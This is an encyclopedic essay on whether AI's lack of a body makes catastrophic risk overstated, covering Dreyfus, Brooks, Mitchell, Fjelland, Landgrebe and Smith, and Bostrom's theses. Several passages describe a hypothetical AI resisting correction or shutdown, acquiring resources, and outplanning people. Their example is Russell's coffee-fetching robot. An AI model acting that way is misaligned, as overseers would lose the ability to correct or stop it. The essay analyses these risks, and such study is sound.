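# Embodiment arguments that catastrophic AI risk is overstated

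## The embodiment objection and the risks it is aimed at

The embodiment objection is that catastrophic AI risk is overstated because AI systems have no body through which to know and change the world. Its best-known sources are the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, who traced human understanding to bodily skill, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who named three conditions that a dangerous AI would have to meet. Much of the argument is older than today's language models, which learn to predict text, but it applies to them directly because they have no bodies.

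The embodiment objection usually combines three separate claims about systems without bodies. The understanding claim is that they cannot understand the physical world, the goal claim is that they cannot have or pursue goals about it, and the action claim is that they cannot act effectively in it.

### Catastrophe and its three routes

Writers on AI risk use the words "catastrophic", "extreme" and "existential" loosely. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, found this on both sides of the debate and proposed reserving "existential" for human extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, use a wider set of endpoints: extinction, a collapse from which civilisation can never recover, and a permanent loss of human influence over the future, possibly amid prosperity. They point out that a civilisation-scale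 disaster can be none of these if people survive and can rebuild. "Catastrophic risk" covers such disasters as well as the permanent endpoints. An argument that machines without bodies could never find and kill the last human would therefore not address most catastrophes.

The route to catastrophe that most people have in mind is loss of control, in which people cannot stop AI systems from pursuing unintended goals. Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the usual argument as follows. People cannot state exactly what they want, much as King Midas failed to when he wished for everything he touched to turn to gold. A capable system pursues the stated goal, which is easier if it keeps running and gathers resources. It may also improve its own abilities until they far exceed those of humans. When people notice the mismatch and try to correct the system or shut it down, it resists, and it succeeds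 because it plans and persuades better than they do. The argument includes little detail on how planning turns into physical effect (the system might "manipulate complex systems" or exploit unknown vulnerabilities), and embodiment sceptics challenge that step.

In misuse, a person supplies the aim and uses AI to reach it. Swoboda and colleagues cite a 2022 demonstration by Urbina and colleagues that a system for designing medicines could generate thousands of potential chemical warfare agents, some possibly deadlier than any known. The system had no body and no intent to harm anyone, but a person who wanted to use its output would supply the intent and do the physical work.

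Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, argued that the usual division of AI risk into misuse and accident leaves out a third kind of harm. For example, AI might destabilise nuclear deterrence even if no system malfunctions and nobody uses one with malice. This third kind, structural risk, arises from the way many AI systems change institutions, without any single system or user intending the harm. In the gradual version that Sienicki and Sienicki describe, institutions hand consequential decisions to AI, and people slowly lose their practical say in those decisions until they have no realistic way of recovering it. Sienicki and Sienicki add that delegation alone does not show that this has happened, since people may keep the power to reverse it.

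### Two ideas behind loss of control

Most arguments for loss of control rely on two theses that the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that an agent's intelligence puts almost no limit on what its final goal could be, a final goal being one that it pursues for its own sake. Intelligence here means skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends. One of Bostrom's examples is an AI whose only aim is to count the grains of sand on Boracay, an island in the Philippines. He allows exceptions: a very simple system may lack the memory for complicated goals, and a mind that urgently wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about what is possible, not how likely anyone is to build a system with a harmful goal. It implies that greater intelligence alone would not be enough to make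 a machine share human values.

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that some intermediate goals are useful for almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. An agent whose goal lies some way in the future can do more for that goal if it is still running when the time comes, so it has a reason to keep running even if it places no value on its own survival. For similar reasons, it has reason to acquire resources and improve its abilities. Bostrom adds a qualification relevant to embodiment: software that can copy itself or move to other hardware has little reason to protect any particular machine, and much more reason to protect its goal. Sienicki and Sienicki add that whether a given system seeks resources depends on its design and the constraints around it.

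Together, the theses bear on the goal claim because even an abstract goal can give an AI reasons to care about the physical world. Another of Bostrom's examples is an AI that calculates decimal places of pi forever. The calculation requires computers and electricity, so an agent that pursued this goal competently would have reasons to care about both.

### Embodied, situated and grounded

Brooks developed his vocabulary in reaction to an older kind of robot. Shakey, which the Stanford Research Institute built around 1970, operated in bare, carefully lit rooms with large painted blocks. A separate computer turned its camera images into a symbolic description of the room, which a planning program then worked from. Brooks wanted robots that could cope with ordinary offices and moving people, so he connected sensors to motors through many simple modules, with no central model of the world.

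In *New Approaches to Robotics* (1991), Brooks distinguished situated robots from embodied ones. He called a robot situated if it deals with the here and now of its surroundings and not with abstract descriptions of them. He called it embodied if it has a body and experiences the world directly, so that its actions have "immediate feedback on the robots' own sensations". He repeated both definitions with new examples in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01* (Brooks, 2026). Together, the two texts include examples that are both situated and embodied, only one of the two, or neither.

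| Machine | Situated? | Embodied? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers | No | No | It only computes |
| Airline reservation system | Yes | No | Its answers change with its database, but it only sends and receives messages |
| Industrial spray-painting robot of 1991 | No | Yes | It corrects for gravity, but perceives nothing of the object's shape |
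| Robot face that converses and reacts to a person's speech and movement | Yes | Not really | It has a physical presence, but no physical interaction with its surroundings |
| Warehouse robot that avoids people and yields to a light push, whatever its load | Yes | Yes | It senses the scene and controls forces in it |

The robot face shows that a physical machine does not by itself make a system embodied in Brooks's sense. The airline system is the example most like a language-model agent, which is a language model run in a loop with tools that let it browse, make payments or run code. Such an agent reads the current state of a web page or account, changes it, and reads the result. Under the 1991 definitions, it is situated to the extent that its tools report current conditions, but it is not embodied.

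Brooks is surely right that a robot that must help an old person out of bed has to be both situated and embodied. But *Intelligence without Robots*, a reply to his early papers, argued that operating systems and databases are real environments too, and that robotics is neither necessary nor sufficient as a basis for AI research.

Grounding is the connection between a system's symbols or words and the things they are about. In *What General Intelligence Requires*, Bakshi (2026) asks whether a model's internal tokens connect to anything beyond other tokens, a form of the question that goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad. A body is one obvious way to make the connection, and on one influential account people build even their abstract concepts out of bodily experience. But it may not be the only way. A system that sets a product's price and then receives data showing that its stock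 has fallen has some connection to the stock, though it has never touched it.

Shanahan (2025), in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being*, calls language models disembodied because they do not interact, in continuous time, with a lasting and spatially extended world through a body that is the centre of their perception and action. Shanahan distinguishes this from being immaterial, which language models are not, since they run on computers in data centres. A computer can pause a language model between one word and the next for any length of time without changing its output. A cook cannot pause in the same way while boiling a pan, because the pan will boil over.

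Shanahan writes about consciousness and limits his description to chat systems of about early 2024, without tools, image input or memory between conversations. An agent with tools is still disembodied in his sense, but a pause is no longer harmless to it, because an auction it is taking part in, for example, would continue without it.

### The objection in premises

Swoboda and colleagues take arguments that sceptics make in interviews and opinion pieces and set them out as premises and a conclusion, without pinning the whole on any one person. The embodiment objection is not among the three they treat, but the method suits it well. It runs:

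1. The AI systems that people warn about have no bodies, and will have none for as long as the warnings apply.
2. A system without a body cannot grasp the physical world (the understanding claim).
3. A system without a body cannot have or pursue goals about the physical world (the goal claim).
4. A system without a body cannot act effectively in the physical world (the action claim).
5. AI can cause a catastrophe only if an AI system itself grasps the physical world, pursues goals about it and acts effectively in it.
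6. So AI will not cause a catastrophe in that period, and those who warn of one overstate the risk.

The argument is valid, and stronger than it may look. On this account a catastrophe requires understanding, goals and effective action, so any one of the sceptic's three claims would be enough to rule it out, and a critic who accepts the rest of the argument has to answer all three.

The weak point of the objection is its premise that the AI system itself must have all of these abilities. The premise is plausible, or close to it, for loss of control. It is clearly false for misuse, because a person supplies the goal and can also do the physical work and supply much of the understanding. It also fails for structural risk, where no system needs to have a goal about the outcome. The objection therefore applies at full strength to only one of the three routes. To extend it to misuse, a sceptic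 would need a more specific argument, such as that a model without a body has nothing useful to teach a person about laboratory work.

Showing that AI is unlike a human mind is not enough either, because most people who fear AI agree that it is. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of how people on each side of the debate reason, records five chains of argument from four speakers that start from the premise that a superintelligent AI need not be conscious, embodied or similar to a human mind. The speakers conclude that people would fail to predict it, and that this makes it dangerous. Bostrom's theses also do not assume a human-like mind. He allows for a system so alien that nothing in it corresponds to beliefs or desires, but which still steers towards a goal. Sienicki and Sienicki answer the objection that AI has no body by arguing that a body is one channel of influence, alongside software,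 communication networks, organisations and human operators. To argue that the difference makes AI less dangerous, a sceptic has to name an ability that AI lacks because of it and show that the catastrophe depends on that ability.

The critics also have a burden of proof. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that each step on the way to a permanent catastrophe needs its own evidence. Even if every premise about bodies turned out to be false, that would show only that the lack of a body is no safeguard, not that catastrophe is likely.

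Embodiment arguments can support two different conclusions, that AI will never pose a catastrophic danger or that it does not pose one yet. The premise that AI will have no body for as long as the warnings apply can hide a switch from one to the other. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, 2023), a survey by two opponents of the sceptics, usefully separates arguments that the danger is impossible from arguments that it is too distant to worry about, though it is too quick to count both as errors. A philosopher who holds that understanding requires a living body is arguing that the danger will never come, or at least not through current methods. Brooks's dated forecasts support only a delay. He expects the dexterity of robots in actual use to remain "pathetic compared to human hands" beyond 2036, but he expects dexterous robot hands to become generally available between 2030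 and, he hopes, 2040. Someone who accepts both forecasts has grounds for calm about the next few years but can say very little about the 2040s. The value of a delay also depends on how long it takes to make AI safe, and Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy are right that this could take longer than the delay lasts.

### What would count as evidence

The understanding claim gains support if models talk fluently about objects but consistently fail at tasks that depend on things texts seldom spell out, such as how a wet glass slips, and if these failures persist as the models improve in other ways. It loses support if a model that has never had a body can successfully direct a robot or a person through an unfamiliar place. Both kinds of result are easy to misread. A robot may drop the glass because its gripper is poor, even though the model's plan was sound, and a plan may succeed because the training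 text described the same kitchen many times.

The goal claim can be tested by whether agents persist. It is supported if agents stop pursuing a task once people stop prompting them, or treat it as finished when only the paperwork is done. An agent that keeps working towards a physical result over days, and changes its method when something blocks it, counts against the claim. Some defenders will answer that such an agent does not really have a goal, because nothing matters to it. They may be right, but on that reading no behaviour could count against the claim, and the claim would have no bearing on risk, which depends on what the system brings about.

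The action claim is the easiest to test and the easiest to overstate in either direction. Evidence against it includes physical effects that an agent achieves by buying things, by gaining access to the computers that run machines, or by getting people to carry out tasks through payment, persuasion or deception, while repeated failure at simple errands, despite having money and tools, is evidence for it. Much depends on what "effectively" means. An agent that gets one parcel delivered has shown that it can act, but causing a catastrophe would require acting on a large scale, over a long time, and against people who had noticed and were trying to prevent it. An experiment tests much less than that if its organisers open the bank account, brief the staff and repair the mistakes.

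## Hubert Dreyfus's argument from bodily skill, and its use against superintelligence

Hubert Dreyfus was teaching philosophy at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in the 1960s when students from its Artificial Intelligence Laboratory began telling him that they, unlike the philosophers, were making progress on intelligence. He came to think that they had inherited the philosophers' mistakes. Dreyfus (2007), in *Why Heideggerian AI Failed*, traces their programme to Hobbes, who held that reasoning is calculation, and Descartes, who held that the mind works on inner representations of the world. He drew instead on Martin Heidegger and Maurice Merleau-Ponty, who held that understanding begins in practical dealings with things. His argument, which he worked on for almost fifty years, began as a case against one way of programming computers. He added the need for a body later and hardly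 addressed AI risk.

### Why a program could not tell what matters

Dreyfus (1965) reviewed programs that played games, solved problems, translated languages and recognised patterns in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, a paper for the RAND Corporation. All four areas had seen quick early success and bold forecasts, followed by very little progress. Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, had forecast in 1957 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. In October 1960, the chess program he had written with Allen Newell and J. C. Shaw lost in 35 moves to a ten-year-old beginner.

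Dreyfus thought the programs had stalled because, unlike people, they worked through explicit lists of possibilities. One chess player who described his thinking aloud began by noticing that an opposing rook was undefended, and only then started to count out moves. Something at the edge of his attention had already drawn him to the right part of the board.

Chess at least has a fixed set of possible moves, but there is no fixed list of facts that might matter when betting on a horse. A bettor normally looks at the horse's age, its past races and its jockey, but the horse may be allergic to goldenrod, or the jockey may have just quarrelled with the owner. A person who hears either fact sees at once that it matters. A program that checks every fact that might matter will never finish, and one that rules some out in advance will sometimes miss the fact that decides the race.

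Goals raised a similar difficulty. A program needs a goal to sort the relevant facts from the rest, but Dreyfus observed that people often do not know their goals in advance. They feel that something is unsatisfactory, try things, and find out what they wanted when the unease goes away. A programmer cannot enter such a goal as data at the start. This observation is one source of the goal claim, though Dreyfus had not yet connected it with bodies.

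Dreyfus later tied this difficulty to the frame problem in AI. When something changes, a program that stores a description of the world has to work out which of its other facts have changed too. Marvin Minsky, who ran the MIT laboratory, proposed storing descriptions of typical situations, such as a birthday party, together with the facts that normally matter in them. Dreyfus replied that the program would first have to recognise that it was at a birthday party, which would require another stored description, and so on without end.

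In 1965 he blamed all this on one assumption, that thinking consists of simple, definite steps. In his book *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) he divided it into four:

- **Biological:** the brain works by discrete operations, like the on/off switches of a computer.
- **Psychological:** the mind works on pieces of information according to formal rules.
- **Epistemological:** formal rules can capture all knowledge, even if nobody consciously follows them.
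- **Ontological:** the world consists of separate facts, each of which makes sense on its own.

A writer on the blog monomorphic argues that if the epistemological assumption fails, the biological and psychological ones must fail too. That doesn't seem to follow for the biological assumption, because a brain could run entirely on switches without anyone being able to write its knowledge down as rules. The distinction matters because today's AI systems are in the same position.

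### From novice to expert

Dreyfus's positive account of what people do instead came from work with his brother Stuart. Coeckelbergh (2018), in *Skillful coping with and through technologies*, describes a paper of 1980 in which the brothers examined how people learn languages, chess and flying. In *Mind over Machine* (1986) they described five stages, which driving illustrates well:

1. A novice follows rules that need no experience, such as changing gear at a given speed.
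2. An advanced beginner also notices things that nobody has defined, such as the sound of a straining engine.
3. A competent driver, with too much to attend to, chooses a plan and lets it settle what to ignore.
4. A proficient driver sees at once that the car is going too fast for a wet bend, then decides what to do about it.
5. An expert's foot has already come off the accelerator.

On Dreyfus's account, an expert no longer uses the beginner's rules, even unconsciously, just as a child who has learned to ride no longer uses training wheels. If that is right, a programmer who interviews experts and writes down their rules will get the rules for beginners.

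Coeckelbergh separates a strong view, on which experts at work use no rules at all, from a weak view, on which they mix rules with know-how, and thinks Dreyfus held the strong one. The weak view is easier to believe. The chess player above did count out moves once he had found the right place to look, and in 1965 Dreyfus allowed that people sometimes operate like digital computers within some larger process. The weak view is also enough for his argument, because if expert performance has even one indispensable step that rules cannot capture, a program made only of rules will fall short.

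Tacit skill is practical knowledge that people learn by doing and cannot fully put into words. The argument from tacit skill is the most durable part of Dreyfus's case because it does not depend on any particular theory of computers. Tacit skill protects against misuse only to the extent that the relevant laboratory work depends on it.

### Where the body comes in

Dreyfus's 1965 paper mentions the body only in a footnote, where he reports Merleau-Ponty's view that it plays a crucial role in intelligent behaviour and says he will not defend that view there. He defended it in his later books. Sharkey (2023), in *Dreyfus on AI*, summarises his objection to the more ambitious programs of the 1960s, which was that they had no bodies, were not in situations and had no needs. One of Dreyfus's examples is the phrase "stay near me", which may mean pressing close when said to a child in a crowd, or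 staying within a mile when said to an astronaut on the moon. The listener understands the phrase from being in the situation and from what the speaker and listener are doing.

By 2007 the argument had the following steps.

1. People do not meet bare facts and then work out what they mean. A teacher in a classroom ignores the chalk dust in the corners, attends to the writing on the board, and when the room gets hot is drawn to the windows.
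2. Experience keeps refining this. What someone has learned about finding their way around a city changes how the city looks to them, and they need not consult a stored map.
3. What experience picks out depends on what matters to the learner, given its needs, its size and the way it moves, and for people also their culture.
4. So a machine that was to learn to act intelligently in the human world would need a model of a body very much like ours, with our pleasures, pains and desires.
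5. Nobody has any real prospect of building one.

Dreyfus relied for the second step on the neuroscientist Walter Freeman, who recorded electrical activity in the part of a rabbit's brain that handles smell. When a hungry rabbit found food, the connections that had been active strengthened in proportion to how well the food met its need. Afterwards each sniff sent the whole region into one of several stable patterns. Freeman reported that the patterns depended more on what a smell meant to the animal than on the smell itself, and that learning one new smell shifted all the others. Dreyfus took this as a model of how a brain could respond to what matters without looking anything up.

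He also accepted that a computer could run Freeman's model, which Freeman had already programmed. By 2007, this concession had moved the obstacle from computation to the lack of a body and needs for the computation to serve. Rodney Brooks's robots at MIT did have bodies, but Dreyfus thought they responded only to fixed features of their surroundings, as ants do, and so avoided the problem of relevance without solving it.

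The fourth step is the weak point. The third step supports the conclusion that a machine with different needs would find different things relevant, but not that it would find nothing relevant or act stupidly. Dreyfus credits Freeman's rabbits with a sense of what matters, though they do not have human bodies either. His argument therefore supports a limited version of the understanding claim, that a system without a body like ours will not understand the world as we do.

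### The first-step fallacy

Dreyfus's other contribution to the debate is a warning about extrapolation. He took it from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who had watched the early work on machine translation. Researchers solved many problems in the first year and concluded that a working system was close, but they had solved the simple ones, and the few that remained were very hard. Bar-Hillel called this mistake the first-step fallacy. Stuart Dreyfus compared it to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards a flight to the moon.

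Dreyfus applied the warning to Cog, a humanoid robot that Brooks, after his success with insect-like machines, planned with the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Cog was meant to talk, coordinate its eyes and hands, and explore. The project met none of its goals, and the robot ended up in a museum. Dennett blamed a shortage of graduate students and said progress had merely been slow. Dreyfus thought the project rested on the mistaken assumption that insect and human intelligence lie on one continuous scale.

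In 2012 Dreyfus wrote a history of such fallacies, which the encyclopedia article *Hubert Dreyfus's views on artificial intelligence* describes as his last paper on the subject. In it he attacked forecasts of superintelligence arriving through the "singularity", a runaway improvement in machine intelligence. He was bothered chiefly by what he saw as the hope of hard-headed materialists that the singularity would give them what religion used to promise, an escape from death, by letting them turn themselves into information. The futurist Ray Kurzweil is the obvious example. The paper was not a reply to people who feared catastrophe, although in 2007 Dreyfus had dismissed Kurzweil together with Bill Joy, a computer scientist known for warning that intelligent robots could displace humanity.

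The 2012 paper also claimed that there is no reason to think AI research is making progress towards AI, or that AI is even possible. That claim would answer people who fear AI too, but it has held up badly. The first-step fallacy is a real error, but it shows less than Dreyfus wanted. Pointing it out removes one reason to expect superintelligence without giving a reason against it, since some early successes do lead to further progress.

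Dreyfus's warning also applies to only part of the best-known argument for runaway improvement. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, starts from a 1965 article by the statistician I. J. Good, who defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine could design a better one, and so on. Good assumed that someone builds the first ultraintelligent machine, rather than extrapolating from early successes. Dreyfus's warning bears on whether anyone will build it, and perhaps on whether each generation can keep improving on the last. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy add that not knowing the route from present systems to general ones is a poor reason to put off work on safety.

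Dreyfus was open to the opposite mistake. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, accused him of taking his own failure to imagine an algorithm as proof that none existed. Papert's favourite example was Dreyfus's suggestion that a computer-controlled arm could hardly be expected to move fast enough to play ping-pong. Robots have since played it against people. Dreyfus was right that Simon's ten years were far too few for chess, but wrong to suspect that computer chess was near its limit. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, largely by counting out moves at enormous speed, without needing a human player's gift for seeing where to look. This is a bad precedent for the action claim, because a machine can win without doing the task the human way.

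### What learned networks change

An obvious reply to Dreyfus is that he was attacking hand-written rules, which today's systems do not use. But he knew the alternative well. Dreyfus and Dreyfus described AI as having begun with two schools, one built on logic and symbols, the other on statistics and an idealised model of the brain. Neural networks come from the second school. They adjust the strength of many internal connections as they are trained on examples, so a network needs many pictures of strawberries to recognise them but does not need a definition.

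Dreyfus thought these networks supported his view. Components' *Building Heideggerian AI*, an essay on how people measure language models, quotes him saying that they seem to undermine the assumption that one must have a theory of a domain to behave intelligently in it. The essay argues that the success of deep learning has proved him right about intelligence. This argument has considerable merit. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned Go by playing itself, judges positions by recognising patterns, which is closer to how the chess player notices the undefended rook than to anything Simon wrote.

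But if Dreyfus was right about rules, his objection doesn't apply to machines that work without them. A programmer no longer has to list the facts that might matter, because a neural network learns from examples which ones usually do. In the lecture slides *Alchemy and AI*, Wollowski (2024) revisits the four areas where Dreyfus saw stagnation and judges that neural networks now outperform humans in all of them except problem solving. That judgment is generous for translation, where much depends on the text and the judge, and the exception for problem solving dates from May 2024, so it may be outdated. Even so, the four areas are no longer stagnant.

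AI also progressed without anyone first working out how the brain works. In 1965 Dreyfus conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate any physical device that processes information, including the brain, but he called this useless in practice because nobody knew the equations and solving them would take far too long. He thought further progress would need an entirely different sort of machine, and he quoted the mathematician Claude Shannon, who had wondered about a computer that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities". Neural networks fit that description fairly well, and they run on ordinary digital hardware without simulating a brain.

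Sharkey argues that Dreyfus neglected consciousness and the acts of a thinking subject, and so could not object to a theory that reduces intelligence to electrical events. Someone asking whether machines really think may well agree, but the argument is relevant to AI's danger only if some dangerous ability depends on consciousness.

Two parts of Dreyfus's argument still apply to neural networks. The first concerns tacit skill. A language model learns from what people have written, and an expert driver's feel for the pedals isn't written down, so the claim about understanding still has force wherever competence depends on feel. The second concerns the model's sense of relevance, which comes from what mattered to millions of writers with bodies, jobs and families, though the model has nothing at stake itself. This borrowed sense may serve well enough in ordinary conditions, but it is harder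 to say what happens in conditions unlike any that people have written about.

Components also quotes Dreyfus's hope that networks unlike our brains would "make exciting new generalizations and add to our intelligence". Those who fear loss of control worry about systems that generalise differently from people, because they expect them to behave as intended in familiar cases and diverge in new ones. The part of Dreyfus's argument that holds up best now that neural networks exist is his claim that a machine without our body and needs will not see the world as we do. That claim is therefore as useful to the pessimists as to the sceptics.

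### Three later arguments against superintelligence

The Norwegian philosopher Ragnar Fjelland stayed closest to Dreyfus. In *Why General Artificial Intelligence Will Not Be Realized* (2020), he argued that human intelligence is general and depends partly on tacit knowledge, which people acquire by growing up with a body in a culture. Because computers have no body, childhood or culture, he argued, they are "not in the world" and cannot become generally intelligent. This supports the understanding claim. Fjelland anticipated the reply about networks. He accepted that deep learning had done impressive things for specific purposes, but held that general intelligence also needs a grasp of cause and effect, which comes from intervening in the world, not from finding correlations in data.

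Fjelland's point about intervention is a good one, and it applied strongly to the systems of 2020, which mostly sorted data or produced text. It is weaker against a language-model agent, which can change something, such as a price, and see what follows. But the agent's interventions are narrow, and it cannot pick things up, drop them and push them around as a small child does all day. Fjelland still thought AI could do harm. He feared that people who overrate machines and underrate human skill will replace things that work well with things that work worse, a structural risk that does not require general intelligence.

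Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, applied the argument to superintelligence. In a 2019 essay for the *New York Times*, she answered the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who had warned of machines that pursue a badly chosen objective with superhuman competence. One of his examples is a system that is told to reduce carbon dioxide and does so by eliminating people. Mitchell thought such a machine made little sense. She developed the point in *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* (2021), which lists four fallacies in AI forecasting. These include the first-step fallacy, for which she credits Dreyfus, and the belief that intelligence is all in the brain.

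She argues, roughly, that research on embodied cognition suggests human thought, even abstract thought, draws on the systems for perceiving, moving and feeling. In her view, human intelligence is a closely integrated whole in which emotions, desires, a sense of self and common sense support one another, and nothing in psychology or neuroscience supports a "pure rationality" that could be separated from these and given any goal. She concludes that there is no good reason to expect a machine that has superhuman general intelligence but interprets its goals very literally.

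Mitchell makes an unusual version of the goal claim. She says, cautiously, that goals and general intelligence may be inseparable, which challenges Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. She does not say that a machine without a body can have no goals. Her evidence all comes from people, so it shows only how evolution built one kind of mind, while Bostrom's thesis is about what kinds are possible. The success of highly capable machines with nothing like human emotions makes it harder to treat the human pattern as a law.

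Part of Mitchell's point survives, since a system clever enough to outwit everyone would presumably understand what its makers meant by their instruction. Language models support this to some extent, because they usually interpret ordinary-language instructions sensibly. It has become harder to believe that a machine would destroy the world through misunderstanding alone. But Bostrom argued in *Superintelligence* (2014) that a system may know what its makers meant and still pursue the goal it actually has. Swindlers, for example, understand what their victims want without being moved by it. Mitchell's argument would need to show that machines that understand what people want will also be moved by it, and findings about human bodies do not show that.

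AI entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and philosopher Barry Smith make the boldest of the three arguments. Their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022) holds that general machine intelligence is impossible, and the second edition (2025) maintains that position. They argue from mathematics more than from phenomenology. They say human intelligence is a capacity of a complex dynamic system, the brain and nervous system of a living body, and that mathematics cannot model such systems accurately enough for a computer to reproduce what they do. They conclude that no computer will match human intelligence and no machine will have a will to take over human society. The argument supports the understanding claim and, through the point about will, the goal claim.

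Even if the mathematics is right, it counts only against machines that work by modelling a person. Engineers built Deep Blue without modelling Kasparov's nervous system, and language models without writing down the equations of a brain. Dreyfus recognised this limitation in 1965 when, after rejecting the idea that people think in discrete steps, he noted that nothing he had said so far prevented computers from processing the same information in their own way. Landgrebe and Smith also argue against machines that don't model people. They say that complex systems keep producing situations that past data do not represent, so a machine trained on past data will fail in them. This is a real limit, and a reason to doubt stories in which a superintelligence foresees the reactions of whole societies years ahead. But it limits people as well, and generals and swindlers have done great harm without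 being able to model such systems accurately.

### Whether a goal needs a body

These arguments all depend on a disagreement about what it takes to have a goal. Dreyfus and his successors hold that only a being to whom things matter can have a goal, and that things matter to a being that can flourish or suffer. On this view, a thermostat does not want the room to be warm. Bostrom and Russell require only that a system's behaviour steer reliably towards some outcome and adjust when something gets in the way. Russell's example is a robot sent to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because it could not then fetch the coffee.

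Dreyfus may well have the better account of human wanting, but loss of control requires only that a system act to achieve a goal, whether or not it cares about that goal. A robot sent to fetch coffee could prevent someone from switching it off without caring about the coffee.

Dreyfus's own theory of skill makes the thin sense easier to satisfy. He insisted that skilled action needs no inner picture of its goal. A person at work senses that something is slightly off and corrects it, without knowing beforehand what "right" would look like. In a note to the 2007 paper, Dreyfus uses temporal-difference reinforcement learning to explain how a rabbit can get to its carrot without expecting a goal state. This procedure learns to estimate the reward still to come and changes course when the estimate drops. Programmers also use it to train software that has never had a body. If it is enough to explain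 how a rabbit pursues a carrot, the lack of a body cannot be what stops software from pursuing things.

Dreyfus can still claim that programs and animals get their goals from different sources. A rabbit's reward comes from its hunger, but software has no appetites, and its reward comes from whoever set up the training. Sceptics are right to reject stories in which a machine spontaneously starts to want power. The usual argument for loss of control does not depend on this, since the goal in it comes from people.

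Vague human needs also remain a practical problem. People often discover what they wanted only as the work goes on, and an assistant who shares their life notices when their aim has shifted. An agent that fixes on the first wording of a request may pursue it persistently and get the wrong thing. Whether that makes the agent useless or dangerous depends on how much it can do before somebody notices.

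## Rodney Brooks's three conditions for a dangerous AI

Rodney Brooks deliberately started from insects when he built robots, though Dreyfus complained that the robots behaved like ants. According to Deccan Herald's *Robotics pioneer says the field has lost its way*, Brooks watched insects in the 1980s and realised that they were far more capable than his robots despite having little brainpower. He shares Dreyfus's view that intelligence begins in dealing with the physical world. But he is an engineer, and Brooks (2017) wrote in an essay on predicting AI that he would never have entered the field if he thought intelligent machines were impossible. He argues against fears of AI by considering what a dangerous machine would have to be able to do and how long people would need to build one.

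### Robots without a model of the world

Robots such as Shakey planned every movement from a stored description of the room, so an error in the description spoiled every later step. In 1986 Brooks proposed dividing the work by behaviour instead. The lowest layer of his design stopped the robot from bumping into things. A second layer made it wander, and a third sent it towards distant places it could see. Each layer ran from sensors to motors, and a higher layer took control by overriding some signals in the layers beneath it. If the exploring layer broke down, the robot still avoided obstacles.

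No layer contained a general description of the room. Brooks defended this in *Elephants Don't Play Chess* (1990) with the slogan "the world is its own best model". A stored map goes out of date when somebody moves a chair, but the room is always current and complete, so a robot that looks often enough can do without the map. Afifi-Sabet explains in *Quote of the day by iRobot co-founder Rodney Brooks* that such a robot has to compute only the most relevant effects of its actions. This avoids a good part of the frame problem. One early result was Genghis, a one-kilogram, insect-like robot that moved its six legs using dozens of small, simple programs.

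In *Intelligence without Representation* (1991), Brooks explained why he started at such a low level. Evolution took about three billion years to get from single cells to insects, but only a few hundred million more to produce apes, and writing and expert knowledge appeared only in the last few thousand years. He inferred that language, reasoning and expertise must be fairly simple once a creature can move about and keep itself alive.

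The claim about difficulty has held up well. Computers have long been able to beat the best chess players, but Brooks (2026) noted in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that nobody had yet demonstrated a robot that could get around an ordinary cluttered home with steps. The claim about order has not held up. Language models learned to write essays and programs without first learning to walk, so engineers did not have to follow the order in which the fossil record shows animals acquired their abilities.

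### The 2014 essay

In 2014 several famous people from outside AI research, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk among them, warned that the technology might threaten humanity. Brooks answered in November with *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), an essay that the robotics site Robohub took over from his company's website. "I say, relax. Chill," he wrote. He thought it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI at any time in the next few hundred years, because a successful one would need three things:

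1. a direct understanding of the world;
2. "dexterous hands and/or other tools that could out manipulate people";
3. a deep understanding of humans, in order to outwit them.

A dangerous AI would also need intent, which Brooks thought the machine learning of the day did nothing to provide. The first condition corresponds to the understanding claim and the second to the action claim, while the requirement of intent is a form of the goal claim. The third condition is that the AI understands people's motives well enough to defeat them, which Dreyfus's arguments address only indirectly.

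Brooks used two of his own products to show how far robots were from meeting these conditions. One was the Roomba, the robot vacuum cleaner from iRobot, the company he co-founded. It starts on a schedule without further instruction, navigates around furniture that has moved since last time, and has three ways of detecting drops such as stairs. When it detects the sound of a lot of dirt in its suction system, it circles the spot until the noise dies down. Brooks thought it was perhaps the most purposeful robot then in use. But it treats a person it is about to hit like any other obstacle, and it has no concept of houses or of the connection between people and dirt.

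Baxter, a factory robot from his next company, Rethink Robotics, had more common sense and less independence. A worker trained it to do a task, which it then repeated. If it dropped a part on the way to a box, it could recognise that it had no reason to finish the movement. If it bumped into someone, it stopped and backed off. But it did not connect the person in its way with the person who had trained it, or even put the two in the same category.

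These are good examples of how far a machine can get in the physical world with almost no understanding of it, but weak evidence about what machines will lack in a hundred years. Brooks knew that the obvious next step was to give a robot general knowledge, and he asked what would happen if someone connected a Roomba or a Baxter to a system like IBM's Watson, which had won a television quiz. He answered that nobody was really trying, because the difficulties were enormous and the benefits unknown. Doug Lenat's Cyc project had spent decades collecting millions of hand-written statements of common sense, and a project at MIT had asked the public to contribute more. Neither had produced a system with even a simple understanding of the world.

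This part of the essay has aged worst. Language models acquired much of that common sense from ordinary text, without anyone writing it out as logical sentences, and researchers have been connecting these models to robots for several years. General knowledge and robots are no longer studied in separate laboratories, though whether the models have a "direct" understanding is a different question.

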